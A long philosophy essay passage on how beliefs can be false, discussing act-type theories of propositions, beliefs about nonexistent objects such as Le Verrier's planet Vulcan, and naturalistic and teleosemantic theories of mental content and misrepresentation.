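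If propositions are types of act, it is unclear what to say about those that nobody has performed. Hanks holds that these types exist anyway, and that they get their truth conditions from possible acts as well as actual ones. Soames, more cautiously, thinks that a type of act exists if people have performed the simpler acts that would make it up, even if nobody has combined them, just as an English sentence exists if people have used its words, even if nobody has said the sentence. So on his view there can be a proposition stating the correct number of pebbles on Brighton beach, provided that somebody has thought of that number and of those pebbles.

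This does not cover the countless molecules that nobody has ever singled out in thought, though it seems true of each one that it is a molecule. Soames replies that a proposition can be true without existing. Socrates no longer exists, but he is dead and people admire him, so a thing can have some properties without existing. If there were an act of predicating being a molecule of one of these molecules, it would represent the molecule correctly, and Soames thinks that is enough for the proposition to be true. He suggests that we may have to give up propositions that no thinker could possibly entertain, and he doubts that this would be much of a loss.

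Merricks holds that propositions exist necessarily, so he avoids the strange claim that something can be true when it does not exist. But the strangeness of that claim does not affect false belief, because Othello cannot judge that Desdemona loves Cassio without performing an act of the relevant type, and performing it guarantees that the type exists.

### Making one act out of several

Speaks argues that the question of what combines the parts of a proposition returns for Soames and Hanks as a question about what combines acts. To think "I am making a mess", Perry has to think of himself in the first person and predicate of himself the property of making a mess. Something must also join these two acts into one, because he can perform both without having that thought. While he is still chasing the man in the mirror, he can think "I must catch him", which is a first-person thought, and predicate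 the same property of the man, who is in fact Perry. (Speaks's own example is a person on fire who sees herself in a mirror.)

We often join acts by means of a plan, as when someone walks to the refrigerator to get a beer. But planning involves beliefs and intentions, which have propositions as their contents, so Perry would need to entertain those propositions before he could entertain this one, and others before those. Perhaps, then, thinking of himself in the first person must cause him to predicate making a mess of himself. Speaks replies that a cause can work through intermediate steps. Seeing the man in the mirror might lead Perry to think about himself, notice the torn bag in his own cart, and conclude that he is making a mess. Seeing the man would then be a cause of the predication, but Perry need not have thought that the man in the mirror was making a mess. Requiring the cause to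 be immediate would rule out some cases in which the intermediate steps are harmless.

Soames could retreat to the view that a proposition is a single act of predicating, no matter how the thinker thinks of its object, but he would then lose his explanation of what Perry discovers. Speaks adds that the problem would reappear for judging. According to Soames, judging that Desdemona loves Cassio consists in predicating loving of them in a way that involves forming dispositions to act accordingly. But merely wondering whether she loves Cassio might make Othello start to treat her as though she did. His predicating would then have caused him to form the dispositions, but he would not have judged anything.

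Speaks leaves open whether some causal account could work, and he accepts that there are complex acts. But his objection shows that predicating does less to solve the unity problem than it first seemed to, at least if propositions include ways of thinking about things.

### Speaks and Merricks

In Speaks's theory, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is the property of *being such that Desdemona loves Cassio*. If she loved him, everything would have this property. She doesn't, so nothing has it, and the proposition is false. A property can exist even if nothing has it. For example, there is a property of being a person ten metres tall, although no one is that tall.

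According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structured Propositions*, Speaks does not have to explain how propositions are about things, because on his view they aren't about anything. Soames objects to a similar proposal by David Lewis on the grounds that no one has explained how a property could represent anything truly or falsely. Speaks can answer that it is enough for things to have the property or lack it. He still has to explain why believing this property amounts to having a belief about Desdemona. He also has to say which properties of this kind there are, and he would bring back Soames's acts of predication if he gave the tempting answer that there is one for everything somebody could predicate of something.

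Trenton Merricks argues in *Propositions* (2015) that propositions are abstract, exist necessarily and have no constituents. He holds that each proposition by its nature represents the world as being a certain way, and that nothing explains why it does. A proposition is false if it represents the world as being a way it is not. Since propositions on this view have no parts, Merricks does not have to explain what combines them. Impossible beliefs, "or" clauses and unthought truths pose no problem for him either. Lorraine Keller (2014) has expressed sympathy for a similar view.

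This simplicity leaves Moore's question unanswered, because Merricks takes it as basic that one proposition is true if Desdemona loves Cassio and another if lions exist. Soames instead takes it as basic that people who predicate represent things as being some way. This is easier to accept, since we know that people think of things as being one way or another, whatever we decide about propositions. But it doesn't explain what makes something that happens in Othello's mind an act of predicating loving, rather than pitying, of Desdemona and Cassio.

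## Beliefs about things that do not exist

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier confirmed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws allowed (the excess is about 43 arcseconds a century). He suggested that an unknown planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was pulling on Mercury. In 1846 he had predicted Neptune in much the same way, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Then a country doctor named Lescarbault wrote that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun. Le Verrier went to question him, and in January 1860 he announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan. He calculated that it went round the Sun in 19 days and 17 hours. There was no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion without one.

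On the constituents view, Le Verrier's belief that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path should have the form

B(Le Verrier, Vulcan, orbiting inside Mercury's path).

All four terms of Othello's belief exist, but Le Verrier's belief about Vulcan lacks its second term, Vulcan itself. If relations need existing terms, Le Verrier did not have the belief. The early whole-proposition view of Moore and Russell has the same difficulty, because there was no Vulcan to be part of a proposition. So do theories on which Le Verrier predicates something of Vulcan, unless people can predicate things of what does not exist. Plato accepted that a statement about nothing is not a statement. But Le Verrier acted on his belief by travelling to a village some 70 kilometres from Paris to interview a stranger, so it is hard to maintain that he had no such belief.

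Frege's version of the whole-proposition view does better, since "Vulcan" can have a sense even if it refers to nothing, and so Le Verrier had something to believe. However, Frege also held that a sentence containing such a name is neither true nor false. This means that Le Verrier's belief was not false, although astronomers now say he was wrong.

The problem also arises for true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006) sets out an argument that no denial of a particular thing's existence can be true. If "Vulcan does not exist" is true, the sentence and each word in it have a meaning. If a name has a meaning only by standing for something, then "Vulcan" stands for something, so Vulcan exists and the sentence is false.

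### Objects in the mind

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon contains its object within itself. He called this "intentional inexistence", where "inexistence" means existing *in* something, not failing to exist. On the traditional reading, Vulcan existed in Le Verrier's act of thinking, whether or not there was such a planet near the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, cites the same book for the view that intentionality is not a real relation and so needs no existing object, which is closer to what Brentano wrote in 1911.

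On the traditional reading, Brentano takes the object of Le Verrier's belief to be something in Le Verrier's mind. This is the wrong object, because a mental object could not pull on Mercury, and Le Verrier would not have needed a telescope to find it. Lescarbault would also have had a separate Vulcan in his own mind, so the two men could not have been discussing the same planet.

In 1894, Brentano's student Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished the content of a thought from its object. The content exists in the mind whenever someone has the thought. The object is what the person thinks about through that content, and it may not exist. Twardowski argued that anyone who denies that a thing exists must be denying the existence of the object, because the content does exist. The two also differ in their properties, since a golden mountain would be made of gold and the content of a thought about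 one is not.

Many philosophers today say something similar. As Berman describes their approach, when Bob has a belief about Julie, who doesn't exist, he has a conception of her, and the conception exists. Berman takes them to mean that the conception is the direct object of Bob's belief. That would bring back the trouble with Brentano's view, since Bob believes that Julie is a person, not that his conception is one. Twardowski's view that Bob thinks *by means of* the conception is better. But Twardowski also held that every such thought has an object, even a thought of something impossible, and it is unclear how a thought can have an object that does not exist.

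### Meinong's non-existent objects

Meinong took the claim literally. He held that every thought has an object and that some of these objects do not exist. On his original theory, an object's properties do not depend on whether it exists, so the golden mountain really is golden and really is a mountain. He also held that there is an object for every set of properties. (These objects are things such as mountains and planets, unlike his objectives, which are what people judge to be so.)

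Meinong's theory answers the argument about "Vulcan does not exist". The name stands for an object, and the sentence is true because that object does not exist. The theory also explains beliefs about the dead. Le Verrier no longer exists, but Meinong can say that he remains an object people can think about. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on the original theory an object that goes out of existence otherwise stays just as it was. It follows that Le Verrier changed very little when he died in 1877.

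A more serious problem for a theory of false belief is that Meinong's theory seems to make Le Verrier's belief about Vulcan's orbit true. If the non-existent planet inside Mercury's path does orbit there, he was wrong only in thinking that it exists. Disagreeing about Vulcan also becomes difficult. In 1862 two other French astronomers used a new sighting to calculate its period, and Radau got 19 days and 22 hours while Valz got 17 days and 13 hours. Meinong's theory includes a planet with each period, so each man could be right about his own planet, unless something else ensures that they were thinking of the same one.

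Russell made two other objections. The first was that the round square would break the law of contradiction, because it would be both round and not round. Meinong replied that the law applies only to what exists. Russell's second objection concerned the existent golden mountain. If there is an object for every set of properties, and existing is a property, then there is an object that is golden, a mountain and existent. So a golden mountain exists, which is plainly false. Meinong could not answer this objection by saying that the object does not exist.

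### Three repairs

Modern followers of Meinong have changed the theory to avoid such results. Terence Parsons (1980) distinguishes "nuclear" properties, such as being golden or being a mountain, from "extranuclear" ones, such as existing, being possible or being thought about by Meinong. Only nuclear properties determine which objects there are, so adding "existent" to the description of a mountain does not produce a mountain that exists. Like Meinong in his later work, Parsons allows a weaker, nuclear counterpart of existence, which the existent golden mountain has even though it doesn't exist.

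Zalta instead distinguishes two ways of having a property. Vulcan *encodes* being a planet, which means roughly that being a planet is part of how Vulcan is characterized. Unlike Neptune, Vulcan does not *exemplify* being a planet. It exemplifies properties such as being an abstract object and being something Le Verrier thought about. Likewise, the existent golden mountain encodes existence without exemplifying it, and the round square encodes being round and being square but exemplifies no shape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonexistent Objects*, Meinong's student Ernst Mally first drew both Parsons's distinction and Zalta's.

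Priest rejects both distinctions. He suspects that philosophers have "gerrymandered" the class of nuclear properties to avoid problems. In his theory, a non-existent object has its characterizing properties only in worlds where it exists. The golden mountain is golden in some merely possible worlds, and the round square is round and square only in impossible ones. In the actual world neither has any shape, because only existing things can have shapes.

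The three theories differ over Le Verrier's mistake. On Parsons's theory, if orbiting is a nuclear property, Vulcan does orbit inside Mercury's path, though nobody could ever have seen it there. Zalta can say that Le Verrier took Vulcan to exemplify the property of orbiting there when it only encodes that property. But when astronomers deny that Vulcan exists, they seem to be denying the existence of a planet, not saying something about an abstract object. Priest's account is the most natural. Vulcan orbits the Sun in worlds where Le Verrier's theory is right, but not in ours, so his belief, like Othello's, is false because it ascribes to an object a property that the object lacks.

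Priest gives no general rule for deciding which properties only existing things can have. His account also faces the problem that many possible planets, differing perhaps in what they are made of, could have disturbed Mercury in the way Le Verrier supposed. Nothing Le Verrier observed or calculated connects his belief with one of them rather than another, so Moore's question about missing facts also arises for missing objects.

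### Replacing the name with a description

Russell's theory of descriptions does without the missing object altogether. It takes two steps. The name "Vulcan" is first treated as short for a description, say "the planet that causes the unexplained part of Mercury's motion". Russell then analyses the sentence containing the description as a general claim. If *D* stands for being a planet that causes this motion, and *O* for orbiting inside Mercury's path, "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path" becomes

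∃*x*(*Dx* ∧ ∀*y*(*Dy* → *y* = *x*) ∧ *Ox*).

In words, there is at least one such planet, there is at most one, and it orbits inside Mercury's path. Since there is no such planet, the whole claim is false. Nothing in it stands for Vulcan. Its constituents include the properties *D* and *O*, which exist even though nothing has *D*. (Mercury's name would need the same treatment.)

"Vulcan does not exist" means that it is not the case that exactly one thing has *D*, which is true. "Vulcan does not orbit inside Mercury's path" is true if it denies the whole claim above, but false if it means that exactly one planet causes the motion and that this planet orbits elsewhere. Radau and Valz can also disagree, as long as they share a description. Each thinks that exactly one planet disturbs Mercury in this way, but they give it different periods.

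The choice of description matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one that mentions Le Verrier and his search for the planet. That might suit a historian, but Le Verrier's own belief was about Mercury and the Sun, not his search.

Reports of searching raise a further problem. "Le Verrier searched for Vulcan" is true, but it would be false if it meant that exactly one planet causes the irregularity in Mercury's orbit and that Le Verrier searched for it. Russell can put the description inside the report of what Le Verrier was trying to do, so that it says he was trying to make it true that there was exactly one such planet and he had found it. This works for searching, but it is less clear how to treat "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus", since worshipping is not an attempt to make some general claim true.

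### Names that are not descriptions

Saul Kripke argued in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, that names do not have the same meanings as descriptions. Many people know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, which is true of several Romans, but they are still talking about Cicero when they use his name. The description a person associates with a name can also be false of the name's bearer. If someone's only information about Socrates is that he died from drinking hemlock, and he in fact died of old age, that person has a false belief about Socrates, not a belief about nobody.

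Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" and "Vulcan" with descriptions, so they might seem to be exceptions, which is why Kripke discusses Neptune. The description "the planet that disturbs Uranus" determined which planet "Neptune" named, but it isn't what "Neptune" means. Neptune could have been knocked off course long ago and never disturbed Uranus, and it would still have been Neptune. If "Vulcan" is the same kind of name, it was meant to contribute a planet to what people said and believed, but there was no such planet.

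Kripke concludes that sentences with names like "Vulcan", which refer to nothing, express no proposition. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this commits Kripke to saying that "Vulcan is smaller than Mercury" expresses no proposition, since it is not obvious what would have to be true for Vulcan to be smaller. Schwarz objects that "I've had breakfast on Vulcan today" seems simply false, because he had breakfast on Earth. "Either Vulcan doesn't exist or it is smaller than Mercury" also makes sense, even from someone who doesn't assume that Vulcan exists.

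Treating a belief's content as the set of possible worlds in which it is true does not help either, if Kripke is right. He thought that when a name has no bearer, no possible thing counts as what it would have named. There would then be no possible world in which Vulcan orbits the Sun, so Le Verrier's belief that it does would have the same content as the belief that seven and five make eleven, which is also true in no possible world.

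### Contents with gaps

Some philosophers who agree with Kripke about names try to keep a content for Le Verrier's belief. Braun (2005), in *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names*, defends the view that a name contributes only the thing it refers to, and he counts "Vulcan" as a mythical name, along with "Pegasus". On his account, which develops an idea of David Kaplan's, a sentence with an empty name expresses a proposition with a gap in it:

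⟨ __ , orbiting inside Mercury's path⟩.

This proposition is false because nothing in the gap has the property. For the same reason, the proposition that Vulcan does not exist is true.

However, every empty name leaves the same gap in a proposition. Spencer, in *The Problem of Empty Names and Russellian Plenitude*, compares "Ahab is a whaler" with "Holmes is a whaler". Neither name refers to anything, so both sentences should express the same gappy proposition, but only the first is true according to *Moby-Dick*. The view also implies that a child who learns that Santa Claus does not exist thereby comes to believe that Vulcan does not exist.

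Braun answers that people can believe one proposition in different ways. The child believes the gappy proposition in a way that involves the name "Santa Claus" and thoughts of presents, and an astronomer believes it in a way that involves Mercury. Spencer instead says that there are several propositions with the same constituents in the same places, and that which of them a sentence expresses depends partly on how its words refer. He defends this by comparing a gold statue with the lump of gold it is made of, which may be two things although they have the same parts in the same arrangement. The comparison makes it less strange that several such propositions exist, but we can at least say how the statue and the lump differ, since only the lump would survive melting.

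The blog post *Millianism and the Metaphysics of Propositions* asks what a mental representation of a gappy proposition would look like, and why anyone should have one in mind. Those who explain belief by inner sentences have a good reply. Le Verrier's inner sentence contains an inner name, just as his written sentences contain "Vulcan", so it has no gap, even though the name stands for nothing. The child's inner sentence contains a different name. But then the two beliefs differ only in their inner sentences, and the gappy proposition accounts only for what the beliefs have in common.

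### Hunting lions and thinking of unicorns

The discussion so far has assumed that anyone who thinks of Vulcan must be related to some object or content. In *Philosophical Studies*, Moore (1922) examines an argument for this assumption and says he thinks the argument may have misled Bradley. According to the argument, when I think of a unicorn I must be thinking of something, because otherwise thinking of a unicorn would be no different from thinking of a griffin, and so there must in some sense be unicorns.

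Moore replies that "I am thinking of a unicorn" only appears to have the same form as "I am hunting a lion". He says the lion sentence is true only if there is a lion and I am hunting it, whereas the unicorn sentence does not state that there is a unicorn and that I am thinking of it. Moore is right about the unicorn sentence, but hunting is a poor example because people can hunt for things that don't exist, as astronomers did when they looked for the supposed planet Vulcan during solar eclipses until 1908. "I am shooting a lion" would have been a better contrast, since it can be true only if there is a lion.

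Moore then proposes that thinking of a unicorn requires considering the hypothesis that something has a certain property, a property such that, if anything had it, there would be a unicorn. This explains how thinking of a unicorn differs from thinking of a griffin without supposing that either exists. Moore admits that this account is incomplete and that he does not know how to complete it. It also suits "a unicorn" better than "Vulcan", unless we replace the name with a description, as Russell did.

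Tim Crane, in *The Objects of Thought* (2013), accepts that Le Verrier's thought about Vulcan had an object and that this object does not exist. Unlike Meinong, he doesn't think this gives Vulcan any being. For Crane, an object of thought is whatever someone is thinking about, and "some" can cover things that do not exist. He denies that Vulcan is a planet or orbits anything. It is true of Vulcan that Le Verrier looked for it and that textbooks mention it, but these truths depend entirely on what people thought and wrote. So "Some things that astronomers looked for do not exist" is true because of facts about astronomers. This seems the most sensible way to talk about Vulcan. But we still need an account of what made Le Verrier's state of mind a thought about Vulcan, since on Crane's view that state has to explain the truths about Vulcan, not the other way round.

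On the *adverbial view*, which Uriah Kriegel has defended, thinking of Vulcan is a way of thinking, as limping is a way of walking. Le Verrier thought "Vulcan-wise". He and Lescarbault could both think this way without being related to a common object, and whether or not the planet existed.

The standard objection to the adverbial view is that it cannot account for some simple inferences. If Le Verrier was thinking of a small planet, he was thinking of a planet. But if "small-planet-wise" is a single adverb, "planet-wise" is not a meaningful part of it, and the inference does not follow. If we divide the adverb, so that he thought small-wise and planet-wise, we can no longer distinguish thinking of a small planet and a hot star from thinking of a hot planet and a small star. Both would be thinking small-wise, planet-wise, hot-wise and star-wise. Frank Jackson raised this problem for adverbial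 theories of perception.

An adverbialist can answer that thinking small-planet-wise is a more specific way of thinking planet-wise, just as being scarlet is a more specific way of being red. That restores the inference, but we would need a separate fact like this for each of the indefinitely many things people can think of. If the thought combines a part for *small* with a part for *planet*, a single explanation covers all these cases. The adverbialist can accept such parts, but adverbialism then comes close to the view that Le Verrier has a sentence in his mind.

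### One theory for both errors?

Othello wrongly combines things that exist, whereas one of the things Le Verrier's belief seems to be about does not exist. Russell's theory of descriptions treats Le Verrier's error as the same kind as Othello's. Being a planet, causing Mercury's extra motion and orbiting inside Mercury's path are all real properties, and Le Verrier wrongly believes that one thing has them all. But Russell's theory of judgment never adequately explained general beliefs, so his two theories do not yet give a single account of false belief. And if Kripke is right about names, the analysis may describe another belief Le Verrier had rather than the one he expressed by using "Vulcan".

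Priest also reduces the two errors to one, by holding that the belief has an object that doesn't exist. Those of us who doubt that a believer can be related to a nonexistent planet will want a better reason to accept this than that it makes the two cases alike.

The view that belief consists in an inner representation accounts for both errors most easily. Othello and Le Verrier each have a representation, so neither needs to be related to a false proposition or a missing planet. Every part of Othello's representation stands for something, while one part of Le Verrier's stands for nothing. Le Verrier's belief can still be false if a simple inner sentence is true only when its name stands for something that has the property in question, and false otherwise. This rule departs from Frege but agrees with what most people say about Le Verrier.

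The inner-sentence account doesn't explain why the empty part of Le Verrier's inner sentence was a name for a planet. Desdemona could have affected Othello in a way that connects part of his thought with her. Vulcan had no effect on Le Verrier, so something else must have made his thought be about Vulcan, perhaps its connections with his thoughts about Mercury, the Sun and gravity.

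## How a physical state can be about something and still be wrong

If Le Verrier had an inner name for Vulcan, something must have made a state of his brain into a name for a planet, even though nobody gave it that meaning the way the lawyer gave one to his toy car. Some philosophers try to explain, using only the kinds of fact that the natural sciences study, how brain states get their content. They call this *naturalising* content.

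Ryder (2009) adds in *Problems of representation II* that a theory of this kind shouldn't imply that we are usually badly mistaken about what we and other people think. A theory on which every mental state means that Bozo is a clown fails this test. More serious theories also have trouble with it, mostly because they leave no room for error or count the wrong cases as errors.

### A cow on a dark night

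A simple proposal is that a mental representation represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory. Let HORSE be the brain state that occurs in a walker when she takes something to be a horse. Horses cause HORSE, so on this theory HORSE represents horses.

But one dark night she takes a cow for a horse (the example is Fodor's). The theory then gives the wrong result:

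1. HORSE represents whatever causes it.
2. Horses cause HORSE, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. So HORSE represents anything that is either a horse or a cow on a dark night.
4. The animal in front of the walker is a cow on a dark night.
5. So HORSE represents the animal correctly, and she has made no mistake.

The same goes for a moose, a haystack or anything else that ever causes HORSE. Each apparent mistake adds its cause to the content of HORSE, and so doesn't count as a mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* because the content becomes a disjunction, a list joined by "or".

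The problem also arises when nobody has made an error. If somebody asks what kind of animal is called Fido, the question may make me think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that I haven't mistaken the question for a dog, but we still need to know why my thought is about dogs rather than about things that are either dogs or questions.

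Accurate perception raises a similar difficulty. When the walker sees a horse in daylight, the horse reflects light, which forms a pattern on her retina, which in turn causes HORSE. Since the horse and the pattern are both causes of HORSE, why does it represent the horse and not the pattern? Philosophers call this the *distality problem*, since the horse is the distant cause. People clearly represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room can walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if she had represented only the light.

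### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske started from the way smoke is a sign of fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state and some background conditions, it is certain to be so. For example, if the doorbells in his neighbourhood ring only when someone is at the door, a ring carries the information that someone is there. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start to ring them, a ring no longer carries that information, but it doesn't carry false information either. Information in this sense is never false, so the content of a belief, which can be false, must be something else.

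Dretske proposed that learning fixes a mental state's content. While a child is learning what horses are, other people correct her until the mental state HORSE occurs only when a horse is present. HORSE then represents horses because it carried information about them during this period. If a cow causes HORSE years later, she has made a mistake.

However, a cow on a dark night would probably also have caused HORSE during the learning period, if one had come along. According to Ryder, Dretske counts what *could* have caused a representation when the child acquired it, as well as what did. By that standard, HORSE never carried the information that there was a horse, only that there was a horse or a cow in the dark. Jesse Prinz counts only the actual causes, which excludes the cow. But good light and patterns on the child's retina were also among the actual causes, and his version doesn't exclude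 them. And if some representations are innate, no learning period fixed what they represent.

We have to know what a state represents before we can say which conditions are good for it. Plenty of light, for example, is good for recognising horses but not for recognising stars. This is a problem for the view that HORSE represents whatever causes it under good conditions, whenever those conditions occur.

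### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer is that mistakes depend on correct uses. Cows sometimes cause HORSE because they can look like horses, and looking like a horse has this effect only because horses cause HORSE, so if horses didn't cause it, cows wouldn't either. But the dependence doesn't go the other way. If the walker bought a better torch, cows might stop causing HORSE while horses went on causing it. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*, and on his theory it is why HORSE represents horses and not cows.

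Fodor also has an answer to the distality problem. A neigh, a hoofprint or a message in any language the walker understands can make her think there is a horse nearby, so the list of sensory patterns that could lead to HORSE is open-ended. He argues that such a list can't figure in a law of nature, whereas the property of being a horse can. This answer works for thoughts that draw on background knowledge, but not for a simple visual detector that responds to a fixed range of patterns.

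The main counterexamples involve causes that have nothing to do with horses. Suppose that a blow to a certain part of the head produces HORSE. It would do so even if horses didn't produce it, so this connection doesn't depend on the one between horses and HORSE, and Fodor's condition isn't met. Fodor replied that he had claimed only that his condition is sufficient for having a content, not that it is necessary. This protects the theory, but if a blow or a suitable magnetic device could produce each of our representations, the theory may not apply to any of them.

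We can also ask why HORSE's causal link to cows depends on its link to horses, and not the reverse. Fodor can't answer that HORSE *means* horse and that applying it to cows is a mistake, since he is using this asymmetry to explain what HORSE means.

### Correlation

Some philosophers think the possibility of error is easy to explain. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, by Sober, Shapiro and Roche, discusses the theory that a belief has a certain content exactly when the two are positively correlated, meaning that the content is more likely to be true when someone has the belief than when they don't. A positive correlation doesn't guarantee that the content is true, so the belief can be false.

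In an invented example, the walker meets 1,000 animals: 200 horses (half of them in good light), 300 cows and 500 sheep. HORSE occurs 240 times: for all 100 horses in good light, 80 of the 100 horses in bad light, and 60 of the cows. A horse-shaped pattern forms on her retina on those occasions and no others.

| Possible content | Probability | Probability given HORSE | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
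| Horse | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 3.75 |
| Cow | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| Horse or cow | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Horse in good light | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 4.17 |
| Horse-shaped pattern on the retina | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 4.17 |

HORSE makes it more likely that there is a horse and slightly less likely that there is a cow. If its content is that there is a horse, a quarter of these thoughts are false, so the theory allows for error. But HORSE is also positively correlated with everything else in the table except cows, so we need a rule for choosing its content. If we choose the candidate with the highest probability given HORSE, "horse or cow" ties with the retinal pattern. If we choose the one with the highest ratio, "horse in good light" ties with the pattern. If we choose the one with the largest increase in probability, "horse" beats "horse or cow", which solves the disjunction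 problem in this example, but the retinal pattern beats both.

Other rules don't seem to help. In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, and 240 hybrids of them. Some could deal with the disjunction problem and others with the distality problem, but none with both.

This doesn't rule out theories that use something besides probabilities and causes. Sober and colleagues themselves identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief with a single content rather than a disjunctive one. Other philosophers had made selection central to their theories long before.

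### What a brain state is for

A thermometer with a leak may show 10°C when the temperature is 12°C. The reading is wrong because the thermometer's function is to show the temperature. Its makers gave it that function, but nobody designed the walker's brain. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which brain states still have functions and get their contents from those functions.

Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. Only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive and have offspring, so hearts were selected for pumping, and pumping is their function. A function in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone intended or imply that anything ought to happen. A thing can still fail to perform its function, as when a diseased heart can't pump blood. Most defenders of teleosemantics understand functions in this historical way, and many allow that functions can come from selection through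 learning as well as through evolution.

By 1986, Dretske was using functions as well. He suggested that a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about. He tested the idea on ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly.

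Dretske concluded that a creature can misrepresent a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing, because then there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could represent instead. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Barry Loewer's reply that learning stops at death, and the list is then complete. Dretske could appeal to signs the creature might have learned if it had lived longer, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work.

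### The frog that snaps at a moving dot

Most of the debate about functions concerns a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view, a state of its visual system makes it shoot out its tongue. Usually the thing is a fly, and the frog eats it. But frogs also snap at lead pellets. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the state means. The same is true when a frog snaps at a small edible beetle, or when a brain-damaged frog snaps at the experimenter's hand.

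| What the state means | Fly | Edible beetle | Moving pellet | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | correct | error | error | error |
| There is frog food | correct | correct | error | error |
| There is something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | correct | error |

Function alone doesn't determine whether the frog's state is about flies, small dark moving things or food. Fodor imagined a pond where all the flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have been equally good for the frogs, so we could say that the state was selected for detecting either. Adding other small dark moving things to the pond doesn't help much, since ancestral frogs survived *because* they responded to small dark moving things, caught them and got food from them, and all of these steps explain why frogs have the mechanism.

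Ruth Millikan (1984) explains what a representation means by how the organism uses it. In a frog, the visual system produces a state and the prey-catching mechanism responds to it. That mechanism exists because it fed ancestral frogs. It fed them in its usual way only when the state corresponded to frog food, so on Millikan's account the state means that there is frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. Such errors can be very common, as long as the state corresponded to food often enough to be worth having.

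Her theory also helps with distality, the problem of why the frog's state represents the fly rather than the light or the retinal image, because the fly is what feeds the frog. One might object that the frog also needed light to see the fly. Artiga replies in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that we should take it as given that the state has occurred and ask what else the prey-catching mechanism needed to succeed. Once the state had occurred, the mechanism still needed a fly but no longer needed the light.

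However, the frog also needed the fly to be free of disease and no crow to be waiting to eat the frog. Millikan says the frog's state doesn't mean "healthy food with no crow nearby", because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information. This reason may not be enough. If a small dark shape can carry the information that there is food, because such shapes usually are food, it could equally carry the information that there is healthy food in a place where most flies are healthy.

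Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about animals called kimu. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They liked being in this state, so every morning they climbed a hill to look at the red sunrise, and so escaped the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, because this is what made it useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will run into a crowd of snorf if somebody plants a red flag among them. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the state represents red. Millikan accepts the consequence, and replies that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. For example, a tortoise can think that there is food somewhere even though it can't see that a thing is nutritious.

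Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. In her theory, a perceptual state represents what the visual system was selected for *responding* to. A frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured frogs whose eyes did. They respond to something small, dark and moving. They also respond to light, but they were selected for this because it was a means of responding to the thing that reflected the light, not the reverse, so the state represents the thing. Neander argues that this fits scientific explanations of vision, in which the brain represents surface features before anything deeper.

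On Neander's account, the frog that snaps at a pellet sees correctly that something small and dark is moving, and it is just unlucky that the thing is not food. The state is in error only when something else produces it, as when the brain-damaged frog attacks a hand. A healthy brain can make such errors too, since a colour illusion may make someone see red where nothing is red. But Neander offers her theory only for sensory representations, so it would need an addition to cover the many false beliefs that go beyond what the senses represent.

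Marc Artiga tries to improve on Millikan. He grants that her theory leaves too many candidates for what a frog's perceptual state represents, since the prey's being small, being edible and being a fly all help to explain why ancestral frogs succeeded. He proposes that the state represents the property that best explains why the others occur together. Dragonflies, for example, have target-detecting neurons that help them catch what they chase about 95 per cent of the time. If they ate only mosquitoes, then on this view the neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, winged and nutritious, while being small doesn't explain why it is winged or nutritious. Similarly, bees that collect water to cool their hive represent it as water, because its being water explains why it is liquid and why it evaporates.

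Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and other insects, so Artiga accepts that the content is "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on, or roughly "bug". This disjunction differs from the one that caused the trouble because it excludes pellets, which never fed dragonflies. Chasing a pellet is therefore still an error.

It may not matter much if we can't settle exactly what the frog represents. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy is mild, rather like vagueness, and that we have good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs. On every answer except Neander's, the frog is wrong about the pellet. So functions can make error possible even where they don't determine a precise content.

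### Beliefs and successful action

In a 1927 paper, Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken believes caterpillars of a certain kind to be poisonous if, after unpleasant experiences, it avoids eating them. The chicken's behaviour gives the belief this content, because avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. On this view, the content of any belief is whatever would make the actions based on it succeed.

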